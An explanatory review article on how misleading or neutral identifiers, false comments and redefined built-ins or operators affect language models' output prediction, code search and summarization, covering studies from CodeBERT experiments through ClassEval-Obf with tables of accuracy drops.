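# How misleading names and comments affect language models' understanding of code

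## What names and comments contribute to a program, and how their influence is measured

Source code is the text in which people write computer programs. Computers carry out its instructions, and programmers read it to repair, extend or check it. Much of what authors add for other programmers, especially descriptive names and explanatory comments, does not affect what the computer does.

Large language models process names, comments and instructions alike as text. They have learned from code in which names and comments mostly match the instructions, and programmers now use them to explain code, review it and look for security flaws. A model that relies largely on names and comments will make mistakes where these are poor. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) mention badly named code, decompiled code (reconstructed from a finished program, usually without the original names) and code written to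 mislead. Researchers measure this reliance by changing names or adding false comments, leaving the instructions unchanged, and counting how many fewer correct answers the model gives.

### Identifiers, comments and docstrings

An identifier is a name a programmer chooses for a variable (a stored value), a parameter (an input to a function), a function (a reusable piece of program) or a class (a template that bundles data with functions). Identifiers make up almost 70% of the characters in code, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017). Developers have to name each new thing they create in a program, whereas prose writers mostly use existing words.

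A comment is a note to human readers. In Python, the language of most of these experiments, a comment starts with a hash sign and runs to the end of the line. Python's syntax ignores comments, except for one at the top of a file that declares the file's character encoding (Python documentation, *Lexical analysis*). A docstring is a description in quotation marks that stands as the first statement of a function. Python stores docstrings, and documentation tools display them, but they don't change what the function computes.

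Researchers often describe code as having two channels. *NatGen* (2022) describes a formal channel with precise meaning, which compilers and interpreters use, and a noisier natural channel of variable names and comments, which people also rely on. Programmers write with both in mind because a machine will execute the code and a colleague will have to maintain it, as *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) notes, drawing on earlier work. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) use this distinction to predict that if a language model understands a program, removing the program's names should mainly hurt the model on tasks about purpose, such as summarizing, and should leave its predictions of the program's results largely intact.

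### A function with the wrong name

Consider a short Python function:

```python
def find_max(numbers):
    largest = 0
    for number in numbers:
        largest = largest + number
    return largest
```

For the list [2, 5, 3], the running value goes from 0 to 2, then to 7, then to 10, and the function returns 10. The function's name and the variable `largest` both suggest that it returns the largest element, which is 5. Only the plus sign in the fourth line shows that it computes a sum. Misleading names like these are meaningful but suggest behavior the code does not have. Le and colleagues give a nearly identical example, a summing function named `compute_max`.

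Here is the function again with neutral names, placeholders that reveal nothing about purpose:

```python
def func0(var0):
    var1 = 0
    for var2 in var0:
        var1 = var1 + var2
    return var1
```

An identifier links the places in a program that refer to the same thing. *More Control Flow Tools*, in the Python documentation, shows that after the assignment `f = fib`, calling `f(100)` runs the same function as `fib(100)`, because both names now refer to that function. Consistent renaming replaces a name everywhere it refers to the same thing. This preserves the links, much as f(x) = x + 1 and f(y) = y + 1 define the same mathematical function. The renaming must be complete, since changing `largest` in one line but not in the others would break a link, and it must not give two different things the same name.

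A false comment can do the misleading in place of the names:

```python
def func0(var0):
    # Return the largest number in the list.
    var1 = 0
    for var2 in var0:
        var1 = var1 + var2
    return var1
```

The result is again 10. The names here are neutral, so the comment is the only source of wrong information. Consistent renaming and adding comments are both behavior-preserving changes, meaning edits to a program's text that don't change its results.

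### Where renaming is not harmless

Suppose the body of `find_max` were the single line `return combine(numbers)`, with `combine` defined in another file. Renaming `combine` to `func1` only in this line would break the program, because no `func1` exists. A reader also cannot work out from the snippet what `combine` does, so its name is the best evidence available. Shen and colleagues call a snippet self-contained when it includes the definitions a reader needs to interpret the changed code, and their main experiments rename only identifiers that the snippet defines. To test outside names as well, they inserted a line of the form `func1 = combine` before the function, which keeps the program working but changes more than its names. The snippet also does not show the code of Python's built-in functions, such as `len` and `sum`, but the language fixes what they do, so a reader can normally trust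 their names completely.

Renaming a parameter can also break calls that use keyword arguments. Python lets a caller pass an input by the parameter's name, as in `find_max(numbers=[2, 5, 3])`. If someone renames the parameter to `var0` without changing that call, Python raises an error because the function no longer accepts `numbers`. The Python documentation therefore advises making parameters positional-only in code for general use, so that callers cannot use the names and later renaming cannot break their programs.

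Some programs also look things up by name while they run. The expression `globals()["find_max"]` fetches the function using its name as a string, and a renaming tool that treats strings as data will not change it. The tutorial chapter *locals and globals* describes this technique and the related function `getattr`. In *What's in a name?*, D'Aprano (2014) told a learner on a Python mailing list that code should generally not depend on what a variable is called, except in functions that inspect the running program or use `eval`, which executes a string as code. A program that prints the name of one of its own functions is a simpler exception, because renaming the function changes what it prints.

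Experimenters can exclude such cases. Shen and colleagues excluded programs in which names could affect lookup or interaction with anything outside the program, and checked that renaming changed only the identifiers in each program's parsed structure. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, ran each renamed program on its original input and confirmed that the output matched. This check is enough when the question concerns only that input, though it does not prove that the original and renamed programs agree on every input.

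### Output prediction and the accuracy drop

In output prediction, a model sees a program and an input and must state the exact result without running the code. Most of the programs come from CruxEval, which has 800 short synthetic functions, and LiveCodeBench, which has solutions that people submitted to programming problems. The usual CruxEval prompt shows the function and then an assertion with a gap, which the model must fill with a plain value. For the example, the assertion would read `assert find_max([2, 5, 3]) == ??`. The prompt tells the model to give the output of the code as written, "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete", so 5 is wrong even if the author meant the function to return the maximum.

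The amount a model can write before giving its final answer varies. For a direct answer, it writes no intermediate steps. Step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning first, and a reasoning model is trained to work at length before answering. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), for example, allowed 200 tokens (word fragments) for a direct answer and 2,000 for step-by-step prompting.

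Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right, and the accuracy drop is what it loses after a change to the code. If a model scores 90% on the original programs and 72% on the changed ones, it has lost 18 percentage points. Relative to the original score it has lost 18/90, or 20%. Lam and colleagues report both figures:

- drop in points = changed score − original score
- relative drop = (changed score − original score) / original score × 100%

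The absolute and relative changes in accuracy are both negative when accuracy falls, but they can rank models differently. A weaker model that falls from 40% to 28% loses 12 points, or 30% of its correct answers, so it looks more robust than the first model by absolute change and less robust by relative change.

Researchers use a directional test to check whether a model's wrong answers match what a misleading name or comment suggests, because a drop in accuracy alone does not show that the model followed the name. For example, if a function that sums a list has a name suggesting that it returns the maximum, an answer of 5 for [2, 5, 3] suggests that the model followed the name, while an answer of 9 looks more like an addition error. The input must have a different sum and maximum, so [5] would not work. Some models might also answer 5 for other reasons, such as its presence in the list,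 so the test needs a baseline, such as how often the same model answers 5 when the names are neutral. Shen and colleagues apply the same logic to written summaries. They give a program the identifiers of a randomly chosen donor program, then check whether the model's summary resembles the donor's description more closely than an unrelated one.

### When names are good evidence

Using names to understand code is reasonable because names in ordinary code usually fit what the code does. Shen and colleagues regard a model's use of this link between names and behavior as expected and often beneficial. Earlier research that they review found that names and other cues also affect human programmers. Descriptive identifiers can help them find defects faster, and misleading landmarks in code can give them a false first impression.

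A calculation with invented numbers shows how the value of a name depends on how carefully the reader checks the code. Suppose that of every 100 functions named `find_max`, 98 return the largest element and 2 return the sum. A reader glances at the body and thinks it adds, and such glances are right 90% of the time. On average, the reader would get this impression from 1.8 of the 2 functions that add and, wrongly, from 9.8 of the 98 that don't. The function is therefore still about 84% likely to return the maximum, so that is the reasonable answer for a hurried reader, even if it turns out to be wrong. If the reader instead traces the code line by line and errs only once in 10,000 attempts, the figures become 1.9998 and 0.0098, which makes the sum more than 99% likely, and if the trace were always right, the name would add no information.

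When a question asks for the output of self-contained code, the instructions determine the answer, so names and comments should not affect it once a reader has followed those instructions. A model that loses accuracy under misleading names either did not follow the logic to the end or let the name override it. This is easier to excuse when the model answers directly, with little room to trace the code, than when it has reasoned at length about a five-line function.

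The standard does not apply to every question about code. A careful reader who is asked what the programmer who wrote `find_max` intended, or whether the function has a bug, should give the name a good deal of weight even after tracing every line. The mismatch between the name and the plus sign is the main evidence that something is wrong.

### Three explanations of a drop

Suppose the summing function was originally called `add_up`, a fitting name, and that a model's accuracy on a large set of such programs is 90% with fitting names, 84% with neutral names and 72% with misleading names. The 18-point drop from fitting to misleading names could happen in three different ways.

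The name `add_up` may have helped the model reach the right answer, perhaps by confirming an uncertain trace of the code, and `func0` gives no such help. The model may instead have answered 5 because the name `find_max` misled it. Or it may have memorized the original answer. Benchmarks are public, and a model trained on text containing `add_up([2, 5, 3])` and its result can produce 10 without working through the program. After the function is renamed, the prompt no longer matches the memorized text.

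Neutral names help separate the effect of losing true information from the effect of adding false information, because they remove the first without adding the second. In the invented scores, the 6 points between fitting and neutral names cannot come from a false cue. The further 12 points between neutral and misleading names may come from one, and a directional test can show whether they do. False comments allow a cleaner comparison. Lam and colleagues strip all comments from their programs before measuring the original score, so adding a false comment does not remove a true one.

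New inputs can help show whether a model is recalling an answer from memory. For example, `add_up` should return 11 for the list [4, 1, 6], for which no published answer exists. If the model answers 10, it has probably repeated the old result. Repeating the whole renaming comparison on new inputs is a stronger test, because a recalled answer cannot help with either version. Any drop that remains after renaming must have another cause.

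| Comparison | Inputs | What could explain a drop |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting names to neutral names | Published | Lost cue or lost memorized answer |
| Fitting names to neutral names | New | Lost cue |
| Neutral names to misleading names | New | False cue, which a directional test can confirm |

The separation is not perfect. Placeholders such as `var1` can make code look unusual, which may reduce a model's accuracy somewhat for reasons that have little to do with meaning. A familiar name can also help a model recall a well-known algorithm, and because this helps on any input, it counts as a useful cue.

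Changing a program's inputs while keeping its names can help show whether a model is recalling published answers. Spiess and colleagues made ten altered inputs for each of 684 CruxEval programs. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, fell from 99.12% on the published inputs to 79.61% on the altered ones, while that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro stayed at about 99%. Recall of published answers would produce such a fall. Another possible cause, as Spiess and colleagues acknowledge, is that the altered inputs may be longer and so harder to trace, but Gemini 3 Pro's steady score makes that unlikely to be the full explanation. Le and colleagues tested for recall more directly. They generated new inputs whose correct outputs differ from the published ones, and counted how often a model still gave the published output. They left out programs that can return only a few values, such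 as True or False, because a wrong answer would often match the published output by chance.

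## Early experiments: scrambled names for CodeBERT and swapped built-ins in Python

Two experiments from 2023 measured how much language models depend on the names in code. Newer tests still use their designs, but their scores are out of date. The models they tested are several generations old, and the strongest recent models do far better on the most similar modern tests.

### Scrambled names in code search and clone detection

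Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained GraphCodeBERT, though they describe their subject as CodeBERT in *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* CodeBERT is a 2020 language model trained on six programming languages. GraphCodeBERT is a 2021 successor that also learned to predict how values pass from one variable to another.

They used two tasks. In code search, the model received a function's documentation comment and had to find that function among 999 others. The score, mean reciprocal rank, is the average of 1 divided by the right function's position in the model's ranking, so a model that always ranked it second would score 50%. In clone detection, the model judged whether two pieces of Java code do the same thing. The F1 score for this task combines the share of reported clones that were real with the share of real clones that the model found.

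Wang and colleagues replaced the names of variables, of functions the code defines, of functions it calls, or of all three. They either used random strings such as `oe4yqk4cit2maq7t` as neutral names or shuffled the existing names to make them misleading, so that `bubble_sort` might become `aes_encryption`. The combinations gave 16 datasets, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest.

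These are the scores for Java, in percent:

| Names replaced | Code search, random | Code search, shuffled | Clone detection, random | Clone detection, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 70.4 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| Variables | 67.7 | 67.1 | 92.6 | 92.5 |
| Function being defined | 60.9 | 58.4 | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| Functions called | 69.8 | 69.8 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| All three | 17.4 | 17.0 | 86.8 | 84.8 |

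Replacing one kind of name at a time with random strings lowered Java code search scores by 2.6, 9.5 and 0.5 points, or 12.6 in total. Replacing all three kinds at once lowered them by 53. The names evidently carry overlapping information, so a search can still find a function whose own name has been replaced if its variables are called `matrix` and `pivot`. In Python, the score fell from 68.2% to about 60% without the original variable names and to about 24% without any of the three kinds.

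Performance fell much less on clone detection than on code search. This fits Le and colleagues' prediction that losing names should mainly hurt tasks that depend on what code is for. A search query describes a function's purpose, often in the same words as the function's name, while two clones share logic that a model can compare. Some of the collapse in code search may also be unavoidable, since a snippet can call functions whose code it doesn't include.

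On average, shuffled names did more harm than random ones, and Wang and colleagues suggest that shuffled names mislead the model. The evidence for this is thin. In Java code search, the largest gap was 2.5 points, for the names of defined functions, and the two methods tied for the names of called functions. In clone detection, shuffling the names of defined functions did slightly less harm than replacing them with random strings. Gaps of a few tenths of a point could easily come from chance differences between training runs. A more important problem is that each copy of the model had trained on code with the same kind of scrambling as its test, so it could learn that names were unreliable. The experiment therefore measures how much a model can still learn from code without good names. It is weaker evidence of how a model that has learned to rely on names handles a false one, as when a programmer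 pastes misleading code into a chatbot.

Wang and colleagues also tried a few examples on ChatGPT. It recognized a solution to a well-known puzzle about dropping eggs from a building, but did not usefully explain the same solution after they scrambled the names and added dummy code. The added code makes it hard to attribute the failure to the names alone. When they replaced C's standard string-copying function with a homemade one called `abc`, ChatGPT still found the security flaw, a copy into a buffer that was too small.

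Modern code search models still have this problem. *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark of C and C++ code, found that every search model it tested did substantially worse when names were replaced with neutral or random ones, including models that did very well on the original code. Among the models with public weights, OASIS declined least, and its training included data meant to make it more robust. By 2022, researchers had started trying to train models not to rely on names.

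### Python built-ins with exchanged meanings

In the scrambled datasets, names are decoration, and a model could ignore them and still follow the logic. The second experiment gave existing names new meanings. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, worked with Python's built-in functions, whose names are normally safe to trust. Their opening example looks like this:

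```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

Python evaluates the right side of the first line before it assigns anything, so afterwards `len` prints and `print` measures length. The correct body is therefore `len(print(x))`. The familiar `print(len(x))` would print `x` itself and then stop with an error, because the printing function returns `None`, which has no length.

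Ignoring names doesn't help here, because only the name shows which function is being called. The model must replace the name's usual meaning with the one assigned in the first line, and use that meaning throughout the body.

Both experiments involve consistent renaming. Exchanging two names everywhere in a program doesn't change what the program does if it defines both names itself. If the names are built-ins, the exchange changes the program's behavior because Python defines them outside the program, but adding a statement at the start that swaps the two built-ins restores it. The correct answer to each test item in the built-ins experiment is therefore the original function with the two names exchanged.

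Miceli-Barone and colleagues built 1,000 such items from functions in 559 public GitHub repositories, choosing two built-ins in each function at random. One item concerns a function called `importfile`, which loads a Python file from a given path. The prompt consists of the line `len, open = open, len`, the function's first line and its docstring. The model then compares two bodies, which differ in these places:

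```python
# Original body, now wrong
with open(path, 'rb') as ifp:
    ... ifp.read(len(MAGIC_NUMBER))

# Corrected body
with len(path, 'rb') as ifp:
    ... ifp.read(open(MAGIC_NUMBER))
```

The function opens the file and reads just enough bytes to check for the marker at the start of compiled Python files. After the swap, the original body fails immediately because `open` now measures length and accepts only one argument.

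In the main experiment, the researchers did not have the models write code, but compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two bodies as continuations of the prompt. An item counted as correct if the corrected body was more probable. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex and GPT-3.5 models, Meta's OPT, Salesforce's CodeGen and Google's FLAN-T5, with 80 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Every model scored 0%, while guessing would give 50%.

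Accuracy was zero throughout, so the researchers measured the effect of size by the loss, which rises as a model puts more of its probability on the wrong body. Among the four original GPT-3 models, the loss rose with every step in size, and the correlation between size and loss was 0.97 (on logarithmic scales). It was 0.94 for both OPT and InstructGPT. The trend was not clear in models trained on code. The correlations for the two versions of CodeGen were 0.46 and 0.10, neither statistically significant. The larger of two Codex models did better than the smaller, but two models are too few to show a trend. When the researchers exchanged functions that were not built-ins, the original GPT-3 models still got worse with size, but their losses were smaller, which suggests that the fixed, very common names of built-ins were harder to override.

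This scoring is difficult for a model because it leaves no room to work through the swap, and the corrected body contains phrases such as `with len(path, 'rb')` that hardly anyone has ever written. The researchers partly addressed this by showing chat models both programs, in both orders, and asking which was more likely to be correct, though the models still had to answer with only a number. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time. Two Claude models from early 2023 did so 10–18% of the time, and the one that was probably larger did better.

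Longer conversations did not help much. When asked to complete `print_len`, ChatGPT explained the swap correctly but then defended `print(len(x))` through several rounds of objections. GPT-4 also began with the wrong line, but it ended with the correct `len(print(x))` on its third attempt, after two pointed questions. Miceli-Barone and colleagues still count its conversation as a failure.

The test followed the format of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that offered up to $100,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had already found that performance on several of the contest's tasks recovered in the largest models, though often only to about the level of the smallest, and that worked examples or step-by-step prompting could change the trend.

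### Languages with altered rules

No one appears to have published results of the original swap test on models from 2025 or 2026. The most similar tests give the model a complete set of rules for a programming language, some of which differ from the usual ones.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a small language resembling C. The prompt contained the language's grammar, formal rules for every operation and a program, and the model had to state the final value of each variable. In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` subtracted, `*` divided and `<` meant "greater than". In another, rare symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script replaced the operators and keywords, so that only the rules explained their meaning. The 162 human-written programs used random variable names, which gave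 no clues. In a separate check, most models matched the formal rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, so the notation was not the main obstacle.

These are the percentages of correct final states on the human-written programs, with the rules in K, one of two formal notations that the researchers used:

| Model | Usual rules | Exchanged operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 78 | 2 | 38 |
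| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 88 | 2 | 58 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

All but the first are reasoning models. For most of them, familiar symbols with new meanings were much harder than symbols they had rarely seen, which suggests that the old meanings interfered. Step-by-step prompting greatly improved the ordinary models under the usual rules but did not help them when the operators were swapped.

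Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, can avoid this failure, but its success depended on program length. On machine-generated programs with a median of almost 800 lines, it scored 69% under the usual rules and 26% with exchanged operators. The notation used for the rules also mattered. With the same exchanged operators, QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored 71% in one notation and 7% in the other, which breaks each operation into smaller steps.

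Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) ran a much smaller test on newer models in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, giving 30 questions on logic and circuits to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On the questions that redefined an operator or a circuit component, Claude and ChatGPT scored 86% and Gemini scored 71%. One question defined AB, which normally means "A and B", as "A or B", and asked for a simpler form of AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A" and the plus sign means "or". Under the new definition the expression is always true. ChatGPT and Gemini answered B, which is right only under the usual definition. Claude answered this question correctly but rejected a definition of a NAND gate that contradicted its name. Each question changes a model's score by about 14 points, so the results show that such errors still happen but give little evidence of how often.

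De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, found the same weakness in simple arithmetic. When they replaced digits and operators with symbols that carried misleading associations, such as real words, reasoning models performed significantly worse. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), which is less closely related, tested five leading models on programming problems in languages that almost nobody uses, such as Befunge-98, in which execution can move in four directions across the page. The best result was 11.2%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, compared with 100% for the same problems in Python. Limited training on these languages is enough to explain that gap, since there is no familiar meaning to override.

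### The trend with model size since 2023

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, give the best evidence on size, because they tested several sizes of the same model families. They kept the altered rules but made the task easier. The model only had to judge whether a program would run or stop with an error and, in the second case, which rule it broke. Here are the scores with step-by-step prompting on human-written programs, again in percent and with the K notation:

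| Model | Parameters (billions) | Usual rules | Exchanged operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 3 | 94 | 76 | 54 |
| Ministral 3 | 8 | 99 | 79 | 77 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 | 99 | 79 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 | 32 | 25 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 | 69 | 49 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 14 | 96 | 74 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32 | 99 | 81 | 72 |

Larger models mostly score higher in every column, the opposite of the 2023 result for GPT-3 and OPT. Size helps a great deal with new symbols. With exchanged operators, the larger models still lose around 20 points, and the design of the test inflates their remaining scores. The programs fall into six equal groups, one valid and five with different errors. Exchanging operators mainly disguises one of these errors, division by zero, which is now written with `*`. A model that read every symbol in the usual way would treat this as a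 harmless multiplication and still get roughly five sixths of the answers right, or 83%. The best scores with exchanged operators are just below this. Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on division by zero fell when the operators were exchanged. Larger models may therefore be getting better at the task in general without getting better at following a rule that contradicts what they have learned.

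The harder test of final values gave a similar result. With exchanged operators, DeepSeek's reasoning models scored 2% at 14 billion parameters, 21% at 32 billion and 2% at 70 billion, though the 70-billion model derives from a different base model. In that study, a model's size did not predict whether it followed the new rules. All the models that scored above 21% were reasoning models, but several other reasoning models scored 2%.

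## ClassEval-Obf: four kinds of renaming and the question of memorized answers

Renaming is milder than giving a language's familiar symbols new meanings, because only the programmer's own names change. In October 2025, Le and colleagues compared four ways of renaming the same programs. They measured the effect on models' summaries and output predictions, then tested whether memorized answers could explain the results.

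They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. None is a reasoning model, and all four are now well behind the strongest systems. But Spiess and colleagues found that the much newer GPT-5.2 also loses accuracy on renamed programs.

The programs came from two benchmarks. Du, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote the 100 Python classes in *ClassEval* by hand, which took about 500 hours, so that models would not already have seen them in training. The classes average 46 lines and cover everyday topics such as games and management systems. The short programs from *LiveCodeBench* (2024) come from LeetCode, a website that runs programming contests.

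### Four sets of names for one program

Take the summing function from the earlier examples, with the fitting name `add_up` and a running total called `total`. These are names of each kind that could replace them:

| Kind of name | Function | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | `method1` | `var2` |
| Look-alike | `IlIllI` | `IllIIl` |
| Unrelated field | `adrenaline_fd` | `glucagon_d6` |
| Misleading | `compute_max` | `largest` |

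Look-alike names are strings of characters that are hard to tell apart, such as a capital I and a lowercase L. The whole function might then look like this:

```python
def IlIllI(IllIlI):
    IllIIl = 0
    for IlIlIl in IllIlI:
        IllIIl = IllIIl + IlIlIl
    return IllIIl
```

It still returns 10 for [2, 5, 3], but a reader has to compare the names letter by letter to see which value goes where. Neutral names such as `var1` and `var2` are also meaningless, but they are easy to tell apart. Misleading names are as easy to tell apart as good ones, so any harm they do should come from their meaning. A model that relies on the meaning of names should therefore do worst with the misleading set, and a model that has trouble keeping track of symbols should do worst with the look-alikes.

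Le and colleagues ran the renamed programs to confirm that they still behaved the same way. They chose the misleading names to suggest the wrong behavior, whereas Shen and colleagues took a complete set of names from another program.

### Summaries of classes and competition programs

For each ClassEval class, a model had to summarize the class as a whole and then each of its methods (the functions inside it). For each competition program, it had to summarize the main function. A second model graded the summaries, and the table gives average grades on a scale of 0 to 100, before and after renaming:

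| What the model summarized | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole classes | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| Methods | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| Competition programs | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

The four models scored within 1.5 points of each other on whole classes with the original names. After renaming, they were 18 points apart, and GPT-4o fell from level with the others to last. One of the classes implements the game Minesweeper, with names such as `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`. With the original names, GPT-4o recognized the game and described how a player wins. After renaming, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game.

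The competition programs suffered much less, and Llama's grade even rose slightly. Their variable names had little to lose, with a median length of about two characters against about eight in ClassEval. The code itself also often gives the purpose away. This is one of the programs that Le and colleagues discuss, here with neutral names:

```python
def func0(var0):
    var0 = list(var0)
    var1 = len(var0)
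    for var2 in range(var1):
        var3 = min(var0[var2], var0[var1 - 1 - var2])
        var0[var2] = var3
        var0[var1 - 1 - var2] = var3
    return "".join(var0)
```

The loop compares two characters at equal distances from the ends of a string and writes the alphabetically earlier one in both places. The result reads the same in both directions, so a careful reader can conclude that the function makes a palindrome. A reader can't work out the name Minesweeper from a grid of numbers in this way without already knowing the game and recognizing its rules. Models may also have recognized some LeetCode solutions from training, since many people publish solutions to the same problems.

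GPT-4o graded all the summaries, including its own. Le and colleagues describe five criteria, among them whether the summary captures the intent and whether it is faithful to the code. The grading prompt they print is simpler and has GPT-4o grade from 1 to 5 how well a summary matches a reference summary, where 5 means the two are equivalent and 3 means the summary captures some of the intent but misses important elements. If each grade is worth 20 points, GPT-4o's class summaries fell from about 4.4 to about 2.9.

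Research gives this kind of grading qualified support. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had nine people and five models grade 1,163 summaries. GPT-4-turbo, an older relative of GPT-4o, was the best of the models and agreed moderately with the people, though it misjudged many summaries. For GPT-4o, the review *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) reports 94.6% agreement with human graders on whether a summary was trivial but only 72% on whether it was sufficient. Random grading errors would mostly cancel out over 100 classes, so they are unlikely to account for a loss of 28.6 points. GPT-4o might favor its own summaries, but after renaming it gave them the lowest grades of all.

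The lost points are harder to interpret. One ClassEval class simulates a vending machine, and its reference description begins with that fact. If a model given the renamed code replied that the class keeps a stock of items and subtracts their prices from a balance, the answer would be accurate, but a grader comparing it with the reference would probably mark it down. Some of the drop therefore reflects information that renaming removed and no reader could have fully recovered, as in the code search experiment of Wang and colleagues. The differences between models are more informative, because all four read the same classes. DeepSeek V3 lost 11 points and GPT-4o lost almost 29, so much of what GPT-4o missed could still be recovered from the renamed code.

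Another limitation is that Le and colleagues combined the kinds of renaming when they scored summaries, so their scores don't distinguish vague summaries of code with empty names from confidently wrong summaries of code with misleading names.

### Output prediction under the four renamings

For output prediction, Le and colleagues kept only the more complicated programs, those with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 15 in ClassEval and 6 in LiveCodeBench. This measure counts the independent paths through a program, so it rises with every branch and loop. The filter left 37 classes and 96 competition programs. The researchers prompted the models to work step by step and included a worked example in the prompt for competition programs.

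The table gives the percentage of outputs that each model predicted correctly on a single attempt:

| Model | Original | Neutral | Look-alike | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ClassEval** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
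| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Renaming lowered every score but one of the 32, the exception being Llama's on ClassEval, which rose slightly with neutral names. In their abstract, Le and colleagues emphasize the consistent losses, but in their conclusion they call accuracy on this task largely unchanged. The table supports both descriptions, depending on the model and the kind of name.

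Look-alike names lowered accuracy more than misleading names in six of the eight comparisons, including all four on LiveCodeBench. Averaged over the models, look-alike names lowered accuracy by about 9 points on ClassEval and 14 on LiveCodeBench, while misleading names lowered it by about 4 and 3. Llama's accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 80.2% to 56.4% with look-alikes but only to 75.5% with misleading names. Even with three tries at each question and only one needing to be right, Llama scored 69.3% with look-alikes, compared with 90.4% with the original names.

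These results suggest that the models had more trouble keeping track of symbols than dealing with false names. The clearest case is DeepSeek V3, which on ClassEval lost about 1 point with misleading names and almost 21 with look-alikes, which have no meaning that could mislead. Tokenization may be part of the reason. A common word such as `total` is usually a single token, but a string like `IllIIl` breaks into several, and the other names contain similar ones. The model therefore has to match whole sequences to know which variable a line refers to. If it reasons in writing, it also has to copy each name exactly, because one wrong letter can turn it into the name of a different variable.

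Overall, misleading names did about as much harm as neutral ones. They were worse than neutral names in four of the eight comparisons and better in the other four. If the models had often followed the false suggestions, misleading names should have been clearly worse. They may have had an offsetting advantage, since `largest` and `count` are easier to keep apart than `var7` and `var8`. But that doesn't explain why the medical terms, which are also distinct words, lowered LiveCodeBench scores by an average of about 9 points. Perhaps their odd endings or their strangeness in code made them hard to follow, but the experiment can't determine whether any of these explanations is right.

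The study also cannot show how often a model relied on a false name, because Le and colleagues did not test whether the wrong answers matched what the false names implied. Their prompts made this error less likely, since a model that writes out each step may detect that a function called `compute_max` is adding.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) found the opposite pattern in much smaller models. The two studies share a senior author, Tien N. Nguyen. On 20 functions of fewer than 15 lines, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. The 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 scored 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. The other five models did too poorly on the original code for names to matter much. These functions have few variables to track, and the scores average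 over many prompts, some of which allowed very little reasoning. Both conditions would make misleading names matter more and the difficulty of tracking variables matter less. The larger models' results therefore don't show that misleading names are generally harmless.

### How firm the differences are

Le and colleagues averaged five runs but did not report significance tests or margins of error. With 37 classes, each class accounts for 2.7 percentage points, so many of the smaller differences on ClassEval could be due to one or two classes.

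The LiveCodeBench scores are all multiples of 1/147, which suggests 147 questions about the 96 programs. If so, Llama answered 118 questions correctly with the original names, 111 with misleading names and 83 with look-alikes. If the questions were independent, chance would almost never produce the drop of 35 for look-alikes, but it could easily produce the drop of 7 for misleading names. This is a rough check, because several programs can solve the same problem, so the questions are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

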